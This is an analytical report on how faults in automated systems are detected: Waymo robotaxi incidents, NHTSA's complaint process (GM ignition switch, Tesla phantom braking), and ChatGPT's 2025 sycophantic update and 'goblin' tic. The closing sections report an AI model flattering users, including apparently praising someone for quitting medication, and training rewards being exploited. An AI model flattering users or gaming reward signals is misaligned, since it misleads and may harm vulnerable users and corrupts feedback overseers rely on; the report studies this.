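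A collision like that can at least draw attention to the hand-signal fault, but the closed-lane fault did not show up in the crash data. Waymo's two filings on freeway closures list 24 entries into closed lanes, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, and the company reported no collision in any of them. If, for illustration, one entry in a hundred ended in a crash, the chance of 24 entries without a crash would be 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. On average, a hundred cars would drive into closed lanes for every one that appeared in the crash data, and the first to appear might have hit a road worker.

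Press reports disagree about how many cars these recalls cover. The June recall covered 3,871, according to both versions of the recall report and NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement letter. For the November recalls, Rivers gives 4,488. The Machine Record, an online incident register, notes a press report that gives 3,871 for November, but that number was probably copied from the June recall. The difference between 3,871 and 4,488 doesn't measure the fleet's growth, because the June recall left out cars that couldn't drive on freeways without a driver.

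### What a rider can see from the back seat

Slade's account shows how much a good witness can contribute. It describes the road, the warning signs and lights, and, most importantly, the order of events. The car tried to merge, couldn't, went through the cones and then accelerated. That order fits one of the causes Waymo later gave. A car that gives too much weight to avoiding vehicles in the next lane might well treat a gap between cones as the safer choice. This is only a guess, but an engineer could check it against the logs within hours. Slade's fear is also informative, because the couple thought they were about to die on a trip that would look uneventful in a count of collisions.

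Slade's account also shows that a rider can see what a car does but not why. Slade wrote that the car "sped away from the cops", but a car that sped up because it had failed to recognise a construction zone would look the same from the back seat. The June remedy improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, so Waymo seems to have found something to correct there, but that doesn't show that the car was trying to escape.

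Riders also can't tell whether the person talking to them over the speaker is steering the car, advising it or just watching. The screen in a Waymo car shows some of the objects the software has detected, but not how the software weighs one danger against another. Riders can't see which software version the car is running either.

The biggest gap in a rider's report is that the rider sees only one car. Slade had no way of knowing that Waymo would count seven such entries in the Bay Area that day. A rider can't tell whether a fault is shared by thousands of cars or limited to one, and a rider who assumes only their car has it may decide that a complaint to customer support is enough. Riders are better placed to report things that happen on many of their own trips, such as sudden braking or drop-offs in awkward places, because they can compare trips and people outside the car would rarely notice.

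### Why neighbours found the honking

In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars honking at one another began waking people who lived beside a San Francisco car park at around four in the morning. Waymo had rented the car park to hold its cars between trips. Sophia Tung, a software engineer whose home overlooked it, began livestreaming the cars, and reporters covered the story.

The cause was a new safety feature that made Waymo's cars honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, to avoid low-speed collisions. The company said the feature had worked well in the city, but it hadn't anticipated how often this would happen in its own car parks. Dozens of its cars were reversing near each other there, so they set off each other's horns. Waymo changed the software that August.

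Riders could hardly have reported the honking, because the cars were empty. The crash order couldn't have captured it either, since the honking was meant to prevent crashes. Waymo's own logs presumably contained every honk, but the horn was designed to sound when a car reversed too close, so an engineer checking single honks would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in how often the cars honked, at what hour, and how close to people's bedrooms.

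The neighbours were well placed to notice that because they stayed in one spot as the fleet came and went, and heard the combined effect of many cars night after night. They were also unusually likely to report it, since someone who has lost a week of sleep has more reason to complain than a rider who has had one strange trip. But they weren't customers and had no trip to rate in the app, which may be why this Waymo fault became known through a live stream.

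## What does the US vehicle regulator do with owner complaints?

Private cars with driver-assistance features also form fleets, but unlike many robotaxis, they have someone in the driving seat who is likely to notice when something goes wrong. In the US, that person can send an owner complaint, officially called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, to the vehicle regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA has opened investigations in response to these complaints, but it also failed for a decade to act on complaints that accurately described a deadly fault in General Motors cars.

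### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how the agency handles complaints. The agency receives more than 6,000 owner complaints a month through its website or by phone, though the person complaining doesn't have to own the vehicle. Each complaint about a particular model goes to the division of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation that handles its manufacturer. Staff there read new complaints daily and remove any that aren't about safety, such as complaints about upholstery, or aren't about the vehicle, such as complaints about a bad road surface.

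Every quarter, manufacturers must also send NHTSA counts of warranty claims, property damage claims and the complaints they have received themselves, along with details of any death or injury that someone blames on a defect. NHTSA's statisticians look for outliers in these figures.

When several complaints seem to describe the same problem, staff combine them into an "issue". An investigator then searches crash databases, insurance records and news reports for similar incidents, compares the vehicle with its competitors, and rates the risk. The most serious issues go to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the director of the defects office decides whether to open an investigation. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, describes this last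 step.

An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA publishes a short description of the problem and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter that the company must answer. NHTSA typically asks for related complaints, warranty claims, test results and the company's view of the problem. If the answers aren't enough, NHTSA can move to an engineering analysis, in which it may test vehicles, survey owners and request data from competitors.

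A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. NHTSA can ask for a recall and ultimately order one, but companies usually file a recall before NHTSA orders it. If NHTSA later doubts that a recall covered enough vehicles or fixed the problem, it can open a recall query, as it did with Waymo's software for responding to school buses.

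Very few complaints lead to a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and judged that 32,482 raised issues needing further review. It counted 88 formal investigations that year but only 37 new ones, so the 88 presumably include cases already under way. It also processed 966 recalls. NHTSA says recalls outnumber investigations because it meets regularly with manufacturers, which often agree to a recall before it opens a case. A complaint can therefore contribute to a recall without a public investigation.

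### How NHTSA weighs severity against frequency

Investigators rate an issue with a grid that NHTSA calls a risk matrix. They choose a row according to how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether a typical driver would notice warning signs, such as a dashboard light, a strange noise or odd handling. They choose a column according to how often the fault occurs. NHTSA gives this generic example:

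| Warning signs | Consequence of failure | Frequency 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or poor | Severe or fatal injury | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| None or poor | Moderate injury | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Good or reasonable | Severe or fatal injury | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Good or reasonable | Moderate injury | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
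| Not considered | Minor injury | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A fault that could kill without warning is rated yellow even at the lowest frequency and red at the next level up, while a fault that causes only minor injuries is rated no higher than yellow, however common it is. This fits NHTSA's decision to open its Waymo school-bus case (PE25013) after a single media report, since the possible victims were children crossing a road.

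The generic matrix doesn't define the five frequency levels in numbers. NHTSA sets them separately for particular hazards and components, such as loss of steering, based on the number of incidents in a defined period, adjusted to give a rate. But investigators can only count the incidents they know about, so if drivers report one fault much more readily than another, it will look more frequent in the matrix even if it isn't.

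The rows for poor warning signs partly compensate for this. Owners will complain about a fault that makes a grinding noise before it hurts anyone, but they may not complain about a hidden fault until the part fails. So it makes sense for NHTSA to treat a hidden fault as urgent after fewer incidents.

### The ignition switch that nobody connected

NHTSA began restructuring its defects office in 2016, two years after General Motors (GM) started recalling 8.7 million US vehicles over a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims and 229 injury claims. NHTSA had received data on the fault since 2003 but never identified it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis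 Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) examined why.

One reason was the volume of complaints. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 per working day, and a single employee did the initial screening of all of them while spending about half of each day on other work. If that left four hours a day for screening, each complaint got about 44 seconds. The screener passed roughly 10% to eight specialised screeners and set aside the other 90%, with no assurance that anyone would look at them again.

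The complaints were also hard to sort. The initial screener estimated that 50–75% named the wrong part of the vehicle and that about a quarter contained too little information to tell whether there was a safety problem. But some of the early complaints about the switch described the problem clearly. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when their knee hit the keys, twice at 65 mph. NHTSA's contractors filed this under "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch". In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM describing the same problem as "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

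GM's own submissions were just as scattered. It classed one employee's account of a knee knocking the key as engine cooling, another's as electrical, and a service bulletin about the key cylinder as steering. Anyone who counted reports by component would have found a few in each category and no obvious pattern.

A Wisconsin state trooper noticed the pattern while investigating a fatal Cobalt crash. The trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off during driving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. The trooper's February 2007 report concluded that the switch had probably moved and prevented the air bags from deploying. GM sent the report to NHTSA that June. Two members of the defects office reviewed it, but neither noted the link between the switch and the air bags.

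Staff were treating the air-bag failures as a separate problem. In September 2007 a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to open in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November. NHTSA's air-bag investigator had argued against it because Cobalts and Ions had a similar rate of air-bag complaints to comparable cars.

In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air-bag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for owner complaints, but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries in the manufacturers' reports. Complaints were a poor guide to this danger because people killed in a crash can't complain, and survivors may not know that the air bag should have opened. Owners who complained about stalling were describing the cause of the air-bag failures, but NHTSA wasn't counting these as air-bag complaints.

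These clues look more obvious in hindsight. Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled vehicles, covering every kind of problem. The audit also didn't assess whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. Still, NHTSA had become no better at recognising the problem by the time of the recall. In roughly the year before it, the initial screener forwarded only 3% of complaints about these vehicles, compared with the usual 10%. The specialised screeners then dismissed 11 complaints about front air bags with notes such as "minimal hazard".

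In its reply, NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations. It said that 8 screeners, 4 data analysts and 16 investigators had received about 1.6 million records over the previous decade. It also said that it now looked for ways a symptom in one vehicle system might lead to a critical failure in another. Looking for these links addresses the mistake with the Cobalt more directly than hiring more screeners would.

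### Missed deadlines

By 2021 the defects office had 88 staff in its main divisions, up from 54 in 2016, but it was opening about as many investigations as before. The 2023 audit found that the office rarely finished them on time. The office's target was 120 days for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query and 365 days for an engineering analysis. In a sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, recall queries for 488 and engineering analyses for 1,001. The final averages must have been higher, because 11 of the 27 investigations were still open when the auditors measured them.

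Seven of eight investigations from 2021 also missed their targets. Their preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 296 days, but this doesn't show that NHTSA had become faster, because half of the eight were unfinished and had been running for less time. Staff blamed the delays on a surge in correspondence, slow answers from manufacturers, and the time it took to word refusals of public petitions tactfully.

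The auditors also found that staff often left out the scores that were supposed to set priorities. Of 182 issues under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score. Investigators hadn't recorded the risk matrix result for 13 of 30 investigations. The auditors then followed ten of the highest-priority issues. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them and hadn't opened an investigation, although three had a red rating. A red rating is supposed to mean an issue needs investigative action, but NHTSA's procedures didn't require anyone to open a case.

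Sophie Shulman, NHTSA's deputy administrator, replied in May 2023 that incomplete files and missed internal deadlines didn't show that the agency was failing to protect people. She wrote that NHTSA presses manufacturers for fixes before and during an investigation, and may keep a case open after a recall to check the remedy. The agency accepted ten of the twelve recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected a proposed standard procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, saying it needed flexibility.

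Shulman's point about open cases is fair, because a long investigation can protect drivers if it keeps pressure on a manufacturer. But it doesn't explain why NHTSA took so long to open investigations into red-rated issues. It also doesn't apply well to the agency's case on Tesla's phantom braking, which stayed open for 1,594 days with no recall to supervise.

### Counting phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows suddenly with nothing in its way. NHTSA's case, PE22002, covered slowdowns in model year 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars while the driver was using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. These features control the car's speed under the driver's supervision. NHTSA treated the slowdowns as separate from automatic emergency braking, which works even when those features are off and sounds a warning when it intervenes.

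*NHTSA Complaint #11461751*, which VehicleFlaws copied from the public record, is typical. A Pennsylvania owner of a 2022 Model 3 reports several episodes on each of three road trips, always on large divided highways, in which the car would "drop 10-20mph on the freeway in an instant". The record lists the affected component as automatic emergency braking, which by NHTSA's account was the wrong system. NHTSA still grouped the complaint with the others. It probably helped that the problem had a popular name, which the ignition-switch fault never had.

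Several different totals have appeared during the case:

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | Complaints to NHTSA |
| 16 February 2022, when the case opened | 354 in the opening document, 314 in the closing one | Complaints to NHTSA |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | Complaints to NHTSA |
| 29 June 2026, when the case closed | 1,182 | Complaints to NHTSA |
| 29 June 2026 | 25,731 | Reports from Tesla |
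| 29 June 2026 | 25,900 | Both together, without duplicates |
| 29 June 2026 | 3,547 | Different vehicles |

The two totals for the opening date differ because NHTSA later revised its list. NHTSA attached the identification numbers of all 354 complaints to its opening document. *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 314 up to the same date, leaving out 41 of the original complaints and adding one. NHTSA gives no reason, but staff may have reread the complaints and decided that some described a different problem.

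NHTSA's and Tesla's totals add up to 26,913, so removing duplicates took out 1,013 reports. That would mean Tesla's records already included about 86% of the complaints made to NHTSA. Those owners didn't necessarily complain twice, because in May 2022 NHTSA sent Tesla copies of the 758 complaints it then had and asked Tesla to count every report it had received or otherwise knew of (NHTSA, 2022).

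The figure of 3,547 counts vehicles, but it is easy to misread because the closing document lists it under "Other", next to the report counts. A note describes it as a "count of unique VIN's" (vehicle identification numbers), and NHTSA doesn't include it in the total of 25,900. The document doesn't specify whose reports the vehicles come from. NHTSA's 1,182 complaints alone are too few to involve 3,547 cars, so these are most likely the cars in Tesla's reports, or in both sets.

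If all 25,900 reports came from these 3,547 cars, each car averaged about seven. That is plausible, because NHTSA had told Tesla to count separately both repeated incidents in the same vehicle and multiple reports of the same incident. The investigation covered 695,000 cars, so treating each report as a different car would suggest that about 3.7% had the problem, whereas 3,547 cars is only about 0.5%. The lower figure includes only cars with a report, and the share that ever braked for no reason could be much higher.

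### Camera-only sensing and the effect of publicity

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving its driver-assistance system from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" this change. Many owners also described shadows across sunny roads. A camera system might misclassify a shadow as an obstacle, and without radar it has no second sensor to check the camera data against. But NHTSA did not conclude that removing the radar caused the problem.

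Complaints to NHTSA began rising in November 2021, several months after the change, so the timing fits only loosely. Tesla was also putting more of these cars on the road and updating their software. The electric car news site Electrek reported that owners of older Model 3 and Model Y cars had noticed more phantom braking too, especially after the camera-only software update of May 2021. If so, the software is a more likely cause than anything specific to the newer cars, though this evidence also comes from owners who chose to speak up.

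NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with publicity, including a Tesla recall in 2021, the opening of its own investigation and several media reports. The complaints' identification numbers give a rough idea of the size of this effect, because NHTSA appears to number complaints about all vehicles in the order they arrive. The first 115 phantom-braking complaints in the closing list made up about 0.4% of the roughly 27,000 numbers they span. The next 199, which complete the 314 received by the date the investigation opened, made up 15% of about 1,300 numbers. Soon after the opening, about 160 more made up 21% of fewer than 800 numbers.

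The cars are unlikely to have become more than 30 times as prone to phantom braking within weeks, though a bad software release could have made some difference. Most of the jump was probably stimulated reporting. NHTSA's own work added to the publicity when the Associated Press reported on its May 2022 letter to Tesla in *US has over 750 complaints of Teslas braking for no reason* (2022). Complaints prompted by the news can still be true, since an owner may have put up with the problem for months before learning that other people had it too. Such complaints are useful evidence of what the cars did, but poor evidence of when the problem started or whether it was getting worse.

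The later decline is similarly hard to interpret. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected slowing. By 4 May, complaints had more than doubled since the investigation opened, though some may have described incidents from before the updates. Reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

The updates may well have helped, but news coverage also faded, and some owners may have become used to the slowdowns or stopped using the features. A better test would compare the number of false slowdowns per mile driven with the features on, before and after each update. NHTSA asked Tesla in 2022 for the miles each car had driven that way, but its closing document gives no such rate.

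### Why NHTSA closed the case

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". A typical complaint described a car losing 10–20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. Neither the complaints to NHTSA nor Tesla's reports included any collisions, injuries or deaths.

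NHTSA's range covers very different events. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. Losing 20 mph in one second is about 8.9, close to an emergency stop on a dry road. Suppose a Tesla travelling at 70 mph loses 20 mph in one second and then holds its speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 22 metres. A driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of 63 metres and avoids a collision, but one following half a second behind starts with only 16 metres and hits the Tesla.

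The public can't tell how many of the slowdowns were dangerous without knowing how hard the cars braked. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the speed and deceleration in 148 clips of false slowdowns from an earlier investigation. When Tesla sent its final response that October, it asked NHTSA in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep marked parts of the response confidential. The closing document doesn't break the slowdowns down by severity.

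The absence of collisions is better evidence here than for Waymo's 24 school-bus passes. If the 25,900 reports were independent, the rule of three would put the collision risk at no more than about one in 8,600 reported events. Drivers are also more likely to report a crash than a scare, so the risk per slowdown is probably lower still. The reports could still miss some collisions, because a driver who runs into the back of a Tesla may get the blame without anyone asking why the Tesla slowed down.

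NHTSA hasn't published a risk matrix rating for phantom braking, but the matrix shows that the decision depended on how severity was judged. A sudden slowdown without warning belongs in the top row if severity means the worst possible outcome, because a rear-end crash on a highway can kill. It would then be red at any frequency above the lowest. If severity means the harm in the reports, phantom braking belongs in the bottom row, where even the most common fault is never red. The phrase "demonstrated hazard" suggests that by 2026 NHTSA was giving more weight to the harm that had occurred.

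NHTSA reached a similar decision that April on a Tesla feature that lets owners move a car remotely with a phone. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the agency had reports of about 100 crashes but closed the case because the crashes were mainly at low speed, caused minor damage and injured nobody.

When NHTSA closed the phantom-braking case, it wrote that doing so was not a finding that the cars were free of safety-related defects. Under US law, a defect is safety-related only if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. NHTSA can therefore lack the evidence to require a recall even when a car has a clear fault, such as braking for no reason. To rule out a safety defect, NHTSA would have had to show that the braking created no unreasonable risk, but the case ended before the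 engineering analysis stage, when the agency usually does the testing needed to show this. In its separate Autopilot investigation, NHTSA did evaluate cars hands-on and compare them with competitors' systems. NHTSA can still act on phantom braking if new evidence appears.

### What the complaints got right

Owners were right that the cars were braking for nothing, as the 148 clips confirm, and that the problem was shared. Complaints to Tesla and to NHTSA described the same conditions. The details about highways, sunshine and shadows gave engineers specific conditions to reproduce, as the Ion driver's remark about a knee hitting the keys could have done in 2003.

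The complaints were less reliable about danger. The slowdowns frightened many drivers, understandably, since a car could suddenly lose 20 mph on a highway, but the reports contain no crashes. The ignition-switch complaints understated the danger, because an engine that stalls and restarts can seem like a nuisance, and owners had no way of knowing that the air bags would also fail.

NHTSA opened the Tesla case about three months after complaints began to rise, whereas the Cobalt complaints never led it to investigate the switch. But Tesla was better placed to see the problem early, because it ended up with about 22 times as many reports as NHTSA and could match them to software versions. The Pennsylvania owner's public record lists the car's model, year and state, but not the version of the software that was driving it.

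## How did users expose flattery and goblins in ChatGPT?

Users of a chatbot often can't tell which version of the model is answering them. By early May 2025, OpenAI had changed the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, five times in a year without changing its name. Users noticed the April 2025 update within a day because ChatGPT had started to flatter them. From late 2025, they gradually noticed that newer models kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI traced both habits at least partly to the rewards it used in training. It withdrew the flattering model within days but took about five months to explain the goblins.

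### Four days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users even when they needed correction or a warning. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that a user on X described it that Friday as "feeling very yes-man like lately". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised a fix.

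Other users posted examples. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. In another screenshot, it appeared to reassure a user who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

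By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying that the system prompt used at launch had "unintended behavior effects". Some of the flattery may therefore have come from the prompt, but OpenAI's own explanation focuses on training.

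### Why the tests favoured the flattering version

OpenAI tests such an update on fixed sets of questions, called offline evaluations, and checks it for safety. Experienced staff also chat with it. Finally, a small number of users try it in an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI tried several candidate versions on users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

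Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between good scores and a few people's impressions. It launched the model and later described this as "the wrong call".

It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, staff had already identified the problem and mainly lacked a way to measure it. Measuring it was feasible, because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

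A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so more data would have made HH look like a more certain improvement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 people that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. After receiving advice that validated them, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they still rated the validating assistants higher.

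According to a comment quoted in Fortune, a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but people hate it when every answer flatters them. This might explain why users would then turn against such a model, and it fits the complaints. But HH's testers also returned more often, so many of them evidently hadn't tired of it by the end of the test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", so the complaints don't show that most users disliked the update. But OpenAI didn't need a majority to justify withdrawing the model, because its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. One genuine screenshot of ChatGPT congratulating someone for stopping their medication is enough to show a serious failure, though not how common it is.

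### How thumbs-up ratings became part of the fault

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Users don't rate the new answers a model writes during training. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' ratings, and that this reward model was too easy to exploit. If the reward model has learned that praise tends to earn a thumbs-up, the model in training can easily score well by adding praise.

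OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary reward still prefers honesty. Suppose it gives a frank answer about the soggy cereal café 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on the thumbs reward and 1 − *w* the weight on the primary one, the total scores are:

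Frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

They are equal when 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.4*w*, which gives *w* = 1/3. Training favours the frank answer below that weight and the flattering one above it. A small increase in the weight can therefore change which answer the model learns to give, and repeated training then reinforces that answer.

The thumbs reward is a plausible cause but probably not the only one. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. According to the Times, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the obvious check of training the same model again without the thumbs reward.

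Thumbs ratings are also a form of user report. When OpenAI only counted them, a rise in thumbs-down could warn it of a fault. Once it trained a model to earn good ratings, the ratings were no longer independent evidence that the model was good. OpenAI also uses them in its A/B tests, so users' liking for agreeable answers could make the model more flattering in training and then make that model look better in testing.

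*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much people reward flattery, using three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often most popular where it was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

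The margin varied widely between the collections behind this average, however. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements by annotators in five countries. Chatbot Arena is more like ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because in both the person who asked the question also judges the answer. The AI researcher John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, suspects that this arrangement produces sycophancy. The comparison supports his suspicion but doesn't prove it, since the collections also differ in their questions and instructions.

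### The admirers who wrote in March

OpenAI had received an earlier sign of trouble in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. The emails weren't complaints, but Altman asked staff to look into them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that they had put this new behaviour "on our radar".

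After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored GG, a version it had released late that month, and described it as more balanced. But Altman had written on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include GG. Both descriptions could be accurate if GG flattered users less than HH did but more than earlier versions had. The rollback kept GG's improvements in maths, science and coding, as well as any flattery it had.

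Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of fault because the people it affects most may enjoy it. The Times identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went to hospital. These cases weren't limited to the four days in April, and the count doesn't show that flattery caused them. But someone who thinks a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth is unlikely to press thumbs-down. OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it couldn't see how often such exchanges happened.

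### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to several changes:

- It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by staff, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
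- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose from several personalities.

The first commitment deals most directly with the mistake in April, though OpenAI didn't say how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and which some users found cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done best, so OpenAI still had a reason to prefer models like it.

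Users still complain about flattery. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* compares complaints that the problem is as bad as ever with a reporter's five tests, which "told a different story". Even if all five had shown no flattery, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The rate may also depend on the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A user whose chatbot has stored months of personal details may therefore get more flattery than a tester who starts afresh.

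### From overfamiliarity to goblins

OpenAI later offered several personalities, and training for one of them, "Nerdy", made ChatGPT mention goblins more often. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

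Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. They propose measuring how many responses contain it and how many use it inappropriately. The first measure only requires a text search, so OpenAI could test the researcher's hunch against its traffic. But a 175% rise only makes the word 2.75 times as common, so if it had appeared in one response in 100,000, it would still be very rare.

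OpenAI decided that the mentions of goblins didn't look especially alarming, which was a reasonable judgement about harm. But such a sharp rise in an odd word was also evidence that something in training was encouraging it, and OpenAI didn't find out what until after the habit had grown.

In March 2026, users of GPT-5.4 began to complain that it kept mentioning goblins. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 reported seeing the word in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. One example was "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". The user linked to similar complaints on Reddit and suggested that readers search their own chat histories. One person's history can't give a rate for all users, but because pants2 named the version and the word, anyone with a chat history could check the report.

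### Tracing the word to a reward

OpenAI had also noticed the increase, and this time it looked at which users were getting the goblins. The Nerdy setting told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

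All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. If the model had just picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

This narrowed the search but didn't establish a cause, because the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others from the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets.

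Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have been for playfulness in general. Training would still have taught the model to use the word "goblin", because it makes the whole high-scoring answer more likely, including that word.

### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked the word during training and found that its use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled with the prompt, they also roughly doubled without it, from a much lower starting point.

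OpenAI attributes the goblins to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the text it is given. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

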